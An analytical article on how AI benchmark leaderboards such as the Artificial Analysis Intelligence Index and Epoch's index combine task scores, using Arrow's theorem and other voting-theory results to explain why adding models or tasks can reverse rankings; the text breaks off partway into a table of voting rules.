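The company changed the tasks one day after publishing Astra's score, which was awkward timing. It said that it had been building parts of v5 for months, had held back updates to keep the index stable during major releases, and was now bringing some forward because models were improving so fast. This explanation is reasonable, and the added tasks test things its users care about. But the company already knew how the leading models scored when it chose which tasks to bring forward.

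### Where Astra's lead over its predecessor came from

In the published scores, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol tied at 61 on v4.1.1, and Astra led by 4 points on v4.2 and by 6 on v4.3. The overall gap is the sum of each task's weight times the gap between the two models on that task.

The table applies this to v4.3, using Artificial Analysis' v4.3 announcement and the task results in its *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Both models ran at max effort.

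| Component | Weight | Astra's margin over Sol | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 5% | 41 points | 2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 19.2 points | 1.9 |
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | about 90 Elo | 0.7 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | about 8 points | 0.4 |
| GDP.pdf | 10% | about 4 points | 0.4 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | 4 points | 0.4 |

These contributions total about 5.9 points. Astra lost a little on GDPval-AA, where it scored about 45 Elo points below Sol, and the tasks missing from the table must roughly offset that loss.

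The largest contribution comes from the hallucination rate, which has one of the smallest weights, at 5 percent. Sol's rate was 92 percent and Astra's was 51 percent, and this 41-point gap affects the index more than a 19-point gap on a component weighted at 10 percent. The weights alone are therefore not enough to determine which tasks decide the ranking.

Astra already led on AA-Omniscience in v4.1.1, which gave it an advantage of about 2 index points at the weights then in use. Since the two models tied overall, Astra must have trailed by about 2 points on the other tasks combined. GDPval-AA, which then carried a fifth of the weight, was one of the tasks on which it trailed.

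Between v4.2 and v4.3, Astra gained another 2 points on Sol, and almost all of that must come from the two exchanged tasks. Terminal-Bench had become too easy to separate the best models. Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 89 percent on version 2.1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. On the harder version 4.0, Opus 5 scored 49.0 percent and Sol 39.9, a gap of 9 points, or 0.9 points on the index.

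### What version 5 did to the gaps

In October, v5.0 replaced much more of the suite, and Astra's lead over Muse Spark grew from 5 points to 20. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists Astra at 57, and its *Muse Spark 1.3* lists the Meta model at 37. Astra's score rose while Muse Spark's fell, so a harder scale alone doesn't explain the change.

The gap between the leader and open-weight models, which anyone can download, grew from 3 points to 12, according to the Chinese news report IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. The 12-point figure uses Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer had promised the weights but not yet released them. IT之家 attributes the wider gap to the larger share of private tasks, now 60 percent of the index's weight, which removed the advantage of models tuned to public questions.

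This can only be part of the explanation. According to the report, the tasks with the most glaring gaps are HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, and neither is in the private 60 percent. On HLE-Diamond, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37 percent and the overall leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 68 percent, which accounts for 3.1 of the 12 points. New public questions can still be uncontaminated, but a real difference in ability would produce the same result.

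Opus 5.5 ranked first with 58 points and Astra second with 57. Opus 5.5 scored highest on FrontierCode 2.0, HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience, and Astra scored highest on Terminal-Bench-Science and CritPt. Because the lead was only about one point, adding a task with a weight of 10 percent would put Astra first if it beat Opus 5.5 on that task by a little more than 10 points.

### Older reversals and a change of graders

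An earlier version change also seems to have reversed the ranking of two prominent models. On v3.0, the news site Aigazine listed Gemini 3 Pro at 73 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 70. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, listed Opus 4.5 at 49 and Gemini 3 Pro at 48 on v4.0, which followed in January 2026. For v4.0, Artificial Analysis had removed MMLU-Pro, the programming task LiveCodeBench and the mathematics competition AIME 2025, and added GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience and CritPt. This evidence is weaker than that for Astra, because it comes from secondary reports and the effort settings may not match.

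The August patch, v4.1.1, kept the same tasks but changed the language models that mark answers on three of them and moved to a corrected edition of τ³-Banking. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that most models moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. A day earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) had put that model at 54, just behind GPT-5.5 at 55. If GPT-5.5 moved by less than a point, the new marking put Muse Spark 1.2 ahead of it. GPT-5.5 may have moved more, since Opus 5, Fable 5 and Sol each rose by two points in the rounded scores. Either way, a one-point lead, such as Muse Spark 1.3's over Astra, is hard to take seriously when a change of marking can move one model by 2.7 points.

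### Elo ratings inside a weighted average

Adding a model cannot reorder the others when models are ranked by their mean scores, but it could shift existing models' ratings on AA-Briefcase. Part of that benchmark's result comes from judges who compare two models' work on the same item. Artificial Analysis turns these comparisons into ratings using Elo, a system from chess in which a model's rating depends on which opponents it beats.

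To prevent this, Artificial Analysis freezes a model's rating when it adds the model to the index. It then converts the rating to a component score:

component score = (Elo − 500) / 2000, with results outside the range from 0 to 1 set to the nearest limit

A gap of 100 Elo points on AA-Briefcase becomes 5 percentage points, or 0.75 points on the index at a weight of 15 percent. Dividing by 1000 instead of 2000 would double the influence of AA-Briefcase, just as Hugging Face's normalisation gave some tasks hidden weight. The company reserves the right to change these parameters as models improve, so it could change the order of models with close scores without changing the list of tasks or the stated weights.

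### How Epoch compares models that took different tasks

Scores from different versions of the Intelligence Index are not on the same scale. Fable 5.1 scored 66 points on v4.1.1 and 53 on v4.3. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids such breaks by estimating a hidden ability that is assumed to underlie all the scores. Psychologists use the same approach, called item response theory, to compare students who sat different exams.

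Each model m has an ability C. Each task b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The equation is

expected score of m on b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability around that point. A program searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the expected scores closest to the real ones.

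Suppose model A has taken only task 1 and scored 73 percent, and model B has taken only task 2 and scored 50 percent. A third model, L, scored 50 percent on task 1 and 27 percent on task 2. With both slopes set to 1, L's results imply that task 2 is one unit harder than task 1. A's score puts its ability one unit above the difficulty of task 1, and B's score puts its ability at the difficulty of task 2. A and B therefore have equal ability, although they have no task in common and their raw scores differ by 23 points.

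The comparison depends entirely on L. If L's developer had trained it on the answers to task 1, task 2 would look harder than it is, and B would look better than it is. In practice many models link the tasks, so one bad link does less harm. Estimating the slopes also requires several links.

Only differences in ability are meaningful. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty does not change any expected score, so Epoch has to fix the scale by convention.

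### Why a new task changes every estimate

Under a weighted average, a new task affects a model's score only through that model's own result. In Epoch's system, it also affects models that never took the task. The new results change the estimated abilities of the models that took it. Those abilities help determine the difficulties and slopes of the older tasks, which in turn determine the estimated abilities of the other models.

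This can reverse the order of two models without retesting either. In the example, suppose two more models, one previously tested on task 1 and the other on task 2, both take a new task 3, and their results suggest that task 2 is harder than L's scores implied. The program raises its estimate of task 2's difficulty, so B's 50 percent counts for more and B moves ahead of A. Adding a model can have the same effect, because its scores also affect the difficulty estimates. In this respect the method is more like the mean win rate than the mean score.

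For two close models that have taken the same tasks, the condition for a reversal resembles the one for a plain average. If the program minimises squared errors, the pull of each task on a model's ability is roughly proportional to

α × p × (1 − p)

where p is the model's expected score. The product p × (1 − p) is 0.25 at an expected score of 50 percent and 0.0475 at 95 percent, so a point gained on a nearly saturated task moves the estimate about a fifth as much. Old tasks fade out as models master them, and nobody has to decide when to remove them.

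Suppose A leads B by an average of g points on n tasks that all have the same pull, and B leads by d points on a new task with k times that pull. With the other estimates held fixed, B overtakes A when

k × d > n × g

If A leads B by an average of 1 point over ten tasks, B must beat A by more than 10 points on a new task to overtake it when the new task has the same slope as the old ones, and by more than 5 when the slope is twice as steep. Artificial Analysis announces its weights in advance, but Epoch's come from the fit, so an organiser who adds a task does not know beforehand how much it will count.

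Epoch's published score for GPT-5.5 Pro rose only slightly, from 161.3 points in one edition of its tables to 161.7 in a later one. In July 2026, The Decoder reported 161 for Fable 5 and 159 for Opus 5. Changes of 0.4 in opposite directions would not reverse the order of those two models, because the gap between their unrounded scores is at least one point. GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 are close enough for a change of that size to decide their order. However, a change in one model's score is not by itself evidence of a reversal, because the whole scale may have shifted.

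### The assumption of a single ability

The method can place models on a common scale only because it assumes that one number describes each model. Since σ always rises with ability, a model with a higher C is predicted to do better on every task. The equation has no term for skill at particular tasks, so when a model with a lower C wins on one, the result counts as an error in the fit.

Results in 2026 often do not follow this pattern. Astra beat Sol by 19 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but fell behind it on GDPval-AA, and no model led on every task in v5. When models have different strengths, a model's estimated general ability depends on which tasks it was tested on. A coding specialist tested mostly on coding will get a high estimate, which a new task in another field could lower sharply.

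Epoch also publishes an index only for software engineering. Opus 5 and Fable 5 tied on it at 161, although Fable 5 was 2 points ahead on the general index. Even under Epoch's method, then, the gap between two models depends on the field.

The two organisations also disagreed about the best models that month. The Intelligence Index had Opus 5 first with 61, Fable 5 second with 60 and Sol third with 59. Epoch's general index ranked these three in the opposite order, with Sol in the lead. The gaps are small enough that measurement error could explain some of the disagreement, but the two indices also combine different tasks by different rules.

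Artificial Analysis has since adopted a version of Epoch's approach alongside its own. It launched a Progress Index with v5. According to IT之家, the index places major language models released since November 2022 on one continuous scale. The company still uses the weighted average to rank current models.

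## What Arrow's theorem says about added models and added tasks

HELM's organisers abandoned the mean win rate partly because it lets the order of two models depend on which other models are on the list. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about elections that settles whether another formula based on rankings could avoid this, and Zhang and Hardt apply it to benchmarks. The theorem is about added models. How a new task can change a ranking depends on other properties of the aggregation rule, which voting theorists studied later.

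### The theorem

According to Arrow's theorem, every ordinal rule for three or more models has at least one of four flaws. The rule sometimes fails to produce a consistent ranking, sometimes contradicts an order that all the tasks agree on, always follows one particular task, or lets a third model affect the order of two others.

Stated exactly, the theorem concerns a rule for n tasks and m models, where n is at least 2 and m is at least 3. (Zhang and Hardt assume at least three tasks, but two are enough.) No ordinal rule meets all of these conditions:

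- Universality: for every possible combination of n task rankings, the rule returns a complete and transitive ranking. Transitive means that if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
- Pareto efficiency: if A is above B on every task, A is above B overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): if two tables of results agree, task by task, on the order of A and B, the rule puts A and B in the same order for both tables.
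- Non-dictatorship: there is no single task whose order of any two models always prevails, whatever the other tasks show.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* makes an exception for "the very simplest of cases". One of these is a leaderboard with only two models, where ranking them by the number of tasks each wins meets all of Arrow's conditions.

A rule can meet any three of the conditions by violating the fourth. Ranking models by their MMLU scores alone violates only non-dictatorship. Listing them alphabetically, whatever their results, violates only Pareto efficiency. The mean win rate violates only IIA. Pairwise majority puts A above B if A wins on more tasks. It violates only universality, because it can put A above B, B above C and C above A.

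Arrow's version of IIA keeps the list of models fixed and varies only their results. Zhang and Hardt let the two tables being compared contain different models, so their version also forbids a newly added model from changing the order of two existing ones.

### How the proof arrives at a dictator

Zhang and Hardt largely follow a standard proof to show that a rule with the first three properties must violate the fourth. A group of tasks is decisive if the overall ranking puts one model above another whenever every task in the group does. The group of all tasks is decisive by Pareto efficiency. Zhang and Hardt show that every decisive group of two or more tasks contains a smaller decisive group. Repeating this step eventually leaves a single decisive task, which is a dictator.

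To see why a group can always shrink, split it into two parts and suppose that the tasks rank three models as follows.

| Tasks | Ranking |
|---|---|
| One part of the group | X, Y, Z |
| The rest of the group | Z, X, Y |
| All tasks outside the group | Y, Z, X |

The whole group ranks X above Y, so X is above Y overall. If X is also above Z overall, the overall ranking agrees with the top-row tasks against all the others on that pair, since only they rank X above Z. If X is not above Z, then Z must be above Y, and the overall ranking agrees with the middle-row tasks against all the others on Z and Y, since only they rank Z above Y. By IIA, the overall ranking will agree with the same part of the group whenever the tasks split this way on that pair, regardless of where they rank other models.

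We still need to show that a group of tasks that prevails on one pair of models prevails on every pair. Suppose the overall ranking puts X above Y when every task in the group does, even if all the other tasks put Y above X. Take results in which the group ranks X first, Y second and W third, and every other task puts Y above both X and W. The overall ranking puts X above Y by assumption and Y above W because every task does, so it puts X above W. The other tasks could have ordered X and W either way, so by IIA the group also decides that pair. Similar steps extend this to every other pair.

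### A fourth model breaks a tie

Zhang and Hardt use an example with nine tasks to show how the mean win rate violates IIA.

| Tasks | Ranking of three models | Ranking with model 4 added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 5 to 7 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 8 and 9 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

With three models, model 1 beats model 2 on six tasks and model 3 on four, for ten wins. Model 2 beats model 1 on three tasks and model 3 on seven, also for ten wins. Zhang and Hardt divide the wins by nine tasks times three models, so models 1 and 2 both have a win rate of 10/27. Model 3 has a win rate of 7/27.

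Adding model 4 doesn't change the order of the other three on any task. But model 2 beats model 4 on all nine tasks, while model 1 beats it on only six, so model 2 now leads model 1 by 19 wins to 16, or 19/36 to 16/36. The paper mistakenly prints 17/36 for model 1, but model 2 leads with either figure. The correct win counts of 16, 19, 9 and 10 add up to 54, the number of comparisons among four models on nine tasks.

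A fourth model that ranked directly below model 1 on every task would have had the opposite effect, with 19 wins for model 1 and 13 for model 2. The order of the top two models therefore depends on which fourth model the organisers include.

Pairwise majority would not rank the models either, because model 1 beats model 2 on six of the nine tasks, model 2 beats model 3 on seven, and model 3 beats model 1 on five.

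### Why IIA does not cover added tasks

Arrow's theorem keeps the number of tasks fixed, so it doesn't compare a suite of n tasks with one of n + 1. It compares tables with the same tasks but different results or, in Zhang and Hardt's version, different models. In election terms, models are candidates and tasks are voters. Adding a task therefore adds a voter, while independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is about candidates.

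A rule can satisfy IIA and still reverse models when tasks are added. The mean score is one such rule, and it produced reversals on the Open LLM Leaderboard and the Intelligence Index. A ranking based on MMLU alone never changes when organisers add tasks, because it ignores them. Any rule that prevented all such reversals would have to disregard the results on new tasks. It is more reasonable to require that when a new task reverses two models, the results on that task justify the change.

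Two conditions from voting theory express this demand. Under reinforcement, if A leads B on both the old suite and the new task, A must also lead B on the combined suite. Participation is a weaker condition that concerns only first place. If adding a task changes the winner, the new winner must not rank below the old one on that task. In an election, this means that no voter gets a worse result by voting than by staying home.

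The mean score and the Borda count satisfy both conditions because they add up points. Suppose model A has 30 Borda points and model B has 28 on a leaderboard with five models, and a new task ranks A fourth and B fifth. A gets one more point and B gets none, so A's lead grows from 2 points to 3 even though both did badly.

This protection holds only if the organisers change nothing else. Version 4.2 of the Intelligence Index also reweighted old tasks, which can reverse the order of two models even if every new task favours the leader. Under the Borda count, adding another model along with the new task can have the same effect. Epoch's method lacks this protection, since a new task can reverse the order of two models that never took it.

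Adding up points is close to the only way to satisfy reinforcement. In 1975 Peyton Young proved that if a rule chooses winners from rankings, treats all voters alike and all candidates alike, and satisfies reinforcement, then it is a scoring rule, possibly with further scoring rules to break ties. A scoring rule awards a fixed number of points for each place. *Axiomatic derivation of scoring rules without the ordering assumption* (Myerson, 1995) reaches a similar result without assuming that ballots are rankings, so it also applies to benchmarks that use the models' scores. It requires neutrality (equal treatment of the candidates) and a condition that a sufficiently large majority must prevail.

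### The median can penalise the better model

The median score lacks this protection. Suppose that two models have run on three tasks and the organisers add a fourth.

| Model | Scores on old tasks | Old median | Score on new task | New median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 50, 60 | 50 | 20 | 35 |
| B | 40, 40, 90 | 40 | 10 | 40 |

A does better than B on the new task but falls behind B on median score. Both models scored below their old medians on the new task, so each median moves halfway towards the next lower score. That score is 20 for A, whose median drops from 50 to 35, and another 40 for B, whose median stays at 40. The size of the drop depends on how each model's middle scores are spaced, which has nothing to do with which model did better on the new task. The mean would have ranked B first both before the task was added (56.7 to 40) and after (45 to 35).

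The median, one of the rules Gordienko and colleagues analyse, is attractive because one extreme result has little effect on it. It satisfies IIA because adding a model does not change any other model's median. It is therefore safe against added models but not against added tasks, while the opposite is true of the Borda count.

### Rules that follow the majority

Another family of rules uses head-to-head comparisons. A Condorcet winner is a model that beats each of the others on a majority of tasks. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician, argued that such a candidate should always win an election. The Borda count can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first. If the models rank A, B, C on three tasks and B, C, A on two, then A beats both rivals on three of the five tasks, but B gets 7 Borda points and A gets 6.

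In 1988 Hervé Moulin proved that, with at least four candidates and 25 voters, no voting rule can both elect every Condorcet winner and satisfy participation. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, reduced the number of voters to 12 using a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. For four candidates and up to 11 voters, the solver constructed a rule that satisfies both requirements, so 12 is the lowest possible threshold.

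The maximin rule shows how the conflict arises. It ranks each model by its worst head-to-head result, measured as tasks won minus tasks lost. Suppose six tasks rank four models as follows.

| Ranking | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| A, D, B, C | 2 |
| B, C, A, D | 2 |
| C, A, D, B | 1 |
| D, B, C, A | 1 |

A's worst result is two wins and four losses, against C. B's worst result is the same, against D. C's worst result is one win and five losses, against B, and D's is the same, against A. A and B therefore tie for first place, and we can suppose that a tie-break puts A first.

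The organisers add a task that ranks the models C, A, B, D. A's record against C falls to two wins and five losses, while B's record against D improves to three wins and four losses. B's record against A is also three wins and four losses. B's worst record is now better than any other model's worst record, so B takes first place alone, even though the new task ranks A above B. The two models' positions depended on their results against C and D, and the new task changed those results in B's favour. If the tie-break had favoured B, a new task with the ranking D, B, A, C would have put A first in the same way.

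Brandt and colleagues proved that with four or more candidates and at least seven voters, maximin violates participation no matter how ties are broken. Moulin had shown that with three candidates, maximin with a fixed tie-break satisfies participation for any number of voters.

HELM's 16 original scenarios and MMLU's 57 subjects both exceed the threshold of 12, and most leaderboards have far more than four models. But these theorems show only that violations are possible, not that they are common. The rule that the solver constructed for up to 11 voters is compatible with maximin in 99.8 percent of cases, which suggests that for small suites, only a few of maximin's results have to change to remove the violations.

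### Reinforcement for whole rankings

Kemeny's rule respects majorities and still satisfies reinforcement for whole rankings, meaning that if two suites produce the same ranking from first to last, the combined suite does too. For each possible overall ranking, the rule counts the pairs of models that each task orders differently from that ranking, adds these counts over all tasks and chooses the ranking with the lowest total. In *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, Young and Levenglick (1978) proved that it is the only neutral rule with both properties.

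But this guarantee does not apply when two suites both put A above B but disagree about other models. Suppose three tasks rank four models A > B > C > D, D > A > B > C, and C > D > A > B. Kemeny's rule chooses D > A > B > C, which has six pairwise disagreements with the task rankings. A fourth task then ranks the models B > C > D > A. Each of the four task rankings now has ten disagreements in total, the lowest possible number, so a tie-break decides. If it selects A > B > C > D, then D drops from first place to last and A takes the lead, although the new task ranked D above A.

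Changing the tie-break only moves the problem to another pair. Brandt and colleagues showed that no version of Kemeny's rule satisfies participation when there are at least four candidates and at least four voters. A later section covers how Kemeny's rule and the Borda count perform on real benchmark data.

### When a new task creates a cycle

Under pairwise majority, if model A beats model B on most of the old tasks and also on the new one, A still has a majority over B. This holds for every pair of models, but the pairwise results may not combine into a ranking.

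Suppose one task ranks three models A, B, C and another ranks them B, C, A. B beats C on both tasks and ties with A, so no model beats B. The organisers then add a third task that ranks them C, A, B. Now A beats B on two of the three tasks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Whichever model is ranked first overall, another model beats it on a majority of tasks. This is a majority cycle, which Condorcet described in 1785. If the third task had ranked the models A, B, C, the majorities would have agreed with that ranking.

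The mean win rate always produces a ranking, but here all three models tie because each comes first, second and third once. The comparison of the rules below assumes that nothing else about the suite changes.

| Rule | Can adding a model reverse two others? | Can a new task that favours the leader put the other model ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | No | No |
| Median score | No | Yes |
| Mean win rate, Borda count | Yes | No |
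| Maximin, Kemeny | Yes | Yes |
| Pairwise majority | No, but it can create a cycle | No, but it can create a cycle |

### Using the size of the scores

The mean score has neither fault in the table. Arrow's theorem does not apply to it, because the mean uses the size of the scores as well as the order of the models. Using the mean seems to be the simplest way to avoid the theorem's limits, but it requires a point on one task to be worth the same as a point on another.

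Zhang and Hardt raise two objections to that assumption. If scores vary much more on one task than on the others, that task can dominate the average and come close to being a dictator. Even if all tasks use the same scale, a one-point gain may be much easier to achieve on some tasks, so the average rewards developers for working on those. Economists have long made a similar objection to adding up different people's satisfaction, which has no common unit. Amartya Sen showed in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* that Arrow's impossibility persists even for rules that use the size of the scores, if each voter's unit and zero point are arbitrary.

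Rescaling scores to make them comparable can bring back the problem with added models, for example when organisers set the lowest score on each task to 0 and the highest to 1 before averaging.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average without D | Average with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| C | 70 | 20 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| D | 10 | 40 | – | 0.20 |

Model D's low score widens the range on task 1 from 20 points to 80. A's 10-point lead over B on that task shrinks from half of the scale to an eighth, so B moves ahead. Hugging Face's normalisation avoids this because chance levels do not depend on the other models.

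Whether the mean score is a good response to Arrow's theorem therefore depends on the suite. The assumption behind the mean is easier to defend for MMLU's 57 exams than for a suite that mixes metrics, such as HELM Lite.

### Restricting the rankings

The other way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to give up universality, the requirement that a rule handle every possible combination of rankings. A rule doesn't need to do this if some combinations can't occur, which may be true of real results. *Beyond Arrow*, a 2026 paper by Polina Gordienko and three co-authors, examines conditions under which pairwise majority always produces a ranking and meets Arrow's other requirements.

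The best-known condition is that the rankings are single-peaked, which means the models can be arranged along a line so that each voter has a favourite and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majorities then form a consistent ranking if the number of voters is odd. With three models, the one in the middle of the line is never a voter's last choice. In Condorcet's cycle, each model is one voter's last choice, so no arrangement makes the rankings single-peaked. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, draws the same conclusion from Black's result.

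*Beyond Arrow* also considers group-separable rankings, in which every set of three or more models splits into two groups and each voter ranks one group entirely above the other. Different voters may prefer different groups. As with single-peakedness, the guarantee requires an odd number of voters. Under the strictest condition, any two voters disagree on at most one pair of models.

In this study, the voters are metrics rather than tasks. Gordienko and her co-authors took HELM's results on the 57 MMLU subjects and ranked the models on each subject by accuracy, running time, output length and other measures. Formal logic, for example, has a majority cycle: GPT-4 is more accurate than Qwen1.5 and gives shorter answers, Qwen1.5 is more accurate and faster than GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 is faster than GPT-4 and gives shorter answers. They found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects, but they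 searched many combinations of models and metrics, so this figure does not measure how common cycles are.

They also averaged each model's ranks on three metrics and then added one model to the list. In 44 subjects, they found a case where the addition reversed the order of two existing models. On world history, adding Llama 2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15 models already on the list, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so only Claude 3 Opus of those two dropped a place in the running-time ranking.

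### How often the conditions held

Gordienko and her co-authors measured how common orderly rankings are by combining 83 sets of models with 42 sets of three to six metrics. This gives 3,486 combinations, or 198,702 sets of rankings across the 57 subjects. Pairwise majority produced a consistent ranking in 93.65 percent of these sets of rankings, compared with 66.64 percent for random rankings. Single-peakedness held on every subject for 40.9 percent of the combinations, group-separability for 34.7 percent and the strictest condition for 13.2 percent.

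The results behind these averages differ greatly between sets of metrics. Four of the six metrics measure accuracy and differ only in how exactly a model's output must match the reference answer. The other two measure efficiency. For sets of three metrics, the share of rankings that met each condition was as follows.

| Metrics | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Majority gives a ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
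| Three for accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100% |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

Three versions of the same measurement naturally agree. With two accuracy metrics and one efficiency metric, the accuracy metrics probably usually outvote the other, so the majority ranking is largely a ranking by accuracy. The bottom row is the hardest test, because it includes both efficiency metrics and only one accuracy metric. There the rankings were single-peaked less often than random rankings, which are single-peaked 46.13 percent of the time. The encouraging overall results therefore depend heavily on near-duplicate metrics, and a suite of near-duplicate tasks would be stable for the same reason. A later section covers Zhang and Hardt's measurements of the trade-off between task diversity and stability.

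Rankings are also less likely to be single-peaked when there are more models. With three metrics, rankings of three models were single-peaked 92.6 percent of the time, but this fell to 22.6 percent for nine models, and most public leaderboards have more than nine.

Majorities can still form a ranking when these conditions fail. Gordienko and her co-authors compared seven classifiers by accuracy, training time and prediction time on a suite of 80 datasets from OpenML, a platform for sharing machine-learning data. Only four datasets met any of the conditions, but pairwise majority ranked the classifiers consistently on 40. On another 21, it at least identified a Condorcet winner. For the remaining 19, they recommend reporting the smallest group of models whose members all beat every model outside the group, which shortened the list of candidates on 18 of them.

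The guarantees in *Beyond Arrow* cover the step that combines metrics within one dataset. Adding a dataset affects the overall ranking only in the next step, when the method selects one representative ranking, a kind of median, from the majority rankings on all the datasets. The paper does not prove that this second step satisfies reinforcement or participation.

Organisers could treat tasks as the voters instead, and the same theorems would apply, but adding a task can destroy the structure they require. In the majority-cycle example, the first two tasks rank the models A, B, C and B, C, A. Both rankings are single-peaked with the models in the order A, B, C along the line. The third task ranks them C, A, B, which is not single-peaked on that line or on any other line that fits the first two rankings. An organiser would therefore have to repeat the check after every addition, and an even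 number of tasks would also allow ties that Black's guarantee does not cover.

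## Replacing the average with a voting rule

Every aggregation rule has some theoretical flaw, so the choice between them also depends on how they behave on real scores. Several research groups have re-ranked existing leaderboards with voting rules and measured how much the results change when tasks drop out, new models arrive or a developer trains on the test data.

### The Kemeny consensus and its approximation

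Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, proposed ranking models by the Kemeny consensus, the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the individual tasks' rankings. Fifteen models have about 1.3 trillion possible orders, and no known method for finding the consensus stays fast as the number of models grows. Colombo and colleagues therefore approximate it with the Borda count, which is quick to calculate. Earlier work had proved that the Borda ranking has at most five times the smallest possible number of disagreements.

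A close approximation to the Kemeny consensus can rank a different model first. In an example from the previous section, three tasks rank the models A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. The Kemeny consensus is A, B, C, which has four pairwise disagreements with the task rankings, summed over the five tasks. Borda count gives B, A, C, which has five.

Borda count, the approximation, also behaves differently from the Kemeny consensus when tasks are added. Colombo and colleagues say the Kemeny consensus satisfies reinforcement for every pair of models, but of the two rules only Borda count does, so the approximation is better in this respect. The experiments with real scores all used Borda count, so they do not show how stable the Kemeny consensus would be.

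### Borda count against the mean

Colombo and colleagues ranked the models on GLUE, SuperGLUE and XTREME, a multilingual suite, by both rules.

| Suite | Models | Kendall's tau between the two rankings | Shared models in the top 3 | In the top 5 | In the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 105 | 0.92 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| SuperGLUE | 24 | 0.91 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| XTREME | 15 | 0.82 | 2 | 4 | 9 |

Mean score and Borda count gave the same winner on all three suites and the same first four places on GLUE and SuperGLUE. The largest change near the top was on XTREME, where PolyGlot came third by mean score and sixth by Borda count. Its mean of 80.6 was 1.2 points above Unicoder's, but Unicoder had 35 Borda points and PolyGlot had 34. PolyGlot's higher mean must come from large margins on some tasks, since the size of a margin doesn't affect Borda count. On GLUE, DIRL rose from eleventh place to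 eighth.

The Borda scores unintentionally give some tasks extra weight. Colombo and colleagues list nine GLUE tasks, on which a model could get at most 945 points even if last place earned one point, but the leader has 1,430. They must have counted more than nine columns. An appendix gives the number as 15, probably because GLUE reports two metrics for some tasks, so that each of those tasks counts twice.

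### Sampling some of the tasks

To test stability, Colombo and colleagues drew tasks at random, ranked the models on them by each rule, and used Kendall's tau to compare each ranking with the same rule's ranking on all tasks. They made 100 draws for each number of tasks. Borda count consistently had the higher correlation, most visibly when the draw contained between a quarter and three quarters of the tasks. They plotted the correlations as curves and gave no values for the individual suites, so the size of the advantage is less clear than its direction.

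Unequal spreads are a likely cause. Suppose a suite has nine unrelated tasks, and the models' scores have a standard deviation of 2 points on eight of them and 10 points on the ninth. The ninth task then accounts for 100/(8 × 4 + 100), or 76 percent, of the variance in the mean scores. A random draw of four tasks has a 4/9 chance of including the ninth, and the ranking by mean score depends largely on whether it does. Borda count replaces the scores on each task with ranks, so every task has the same spread.

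On a saturated suite the result could be the opposite, because even a tiny gap between two models counts as a full place in the ranking, as in the HELM examples. So GLUE, SuperGLUE and XTREME are weak evidence about leaderboards where many models are nearly tied.

The experiment also measures consistency rather than correctness, since it compares each rule with its own full ranking. Listing the models alphabetically would score a perfect 1. In other experiments, Colombo and colleagues applied Borda count to individual items in two ways, using nine datasets of summaries, translations and other generated text. One version pools all items and metrics into one count. The other ranks the models on each metric and then combines those rankings. Both were more stable than the mean when metrics were added or removed, but Kendall's tau between the two versions was only −0.08 to 0.28. If those values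 are right, the two methods gave almost unrelated rankings of the same models, although both were stable. The values are surprisingly low for methods that start from the same item rankings, so they may be wrong.

### When some tasks are faulty

Adding a faulty task, such as DROP on the Open LLM Leaderboard, is a harder test than leaving out a sound one. Colombo and colleagues simulated 20 models on 20 tasks, then replaced some tasks with ones that ranked the models in reverse. The ranking by mean score disagreed with the true order on more than 75% of model pairs after 2, 3 or 5 replacements, depending on the setting. The two-stage Borda count reached that level only after 10 or 11 replacements, about half the tasks.

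Part of this difference comes from how they built the faulty tasks. Neighbouring models differed by an average of 1 point on a faulty task, but by less on a sound one in most settings. If the gap on sound tasks is 0.1 points, two faulty tasks shift the total by 2 points in the wrong direction, while the 18 sound tasks shift it by only 1.8 points in the right one. The mean would be more robust if faulty tasks had the same spread as sound ones. But the set-up is plausible, since DROP's faulty scorer also produced gaps of 20 points or more between models.

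### Eight rules and a human winner

Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, offer benchmark users a choice of eight rules.

| Rule | How it works |
|---|---|
| Plurality | One point for each task on which a model comes first |
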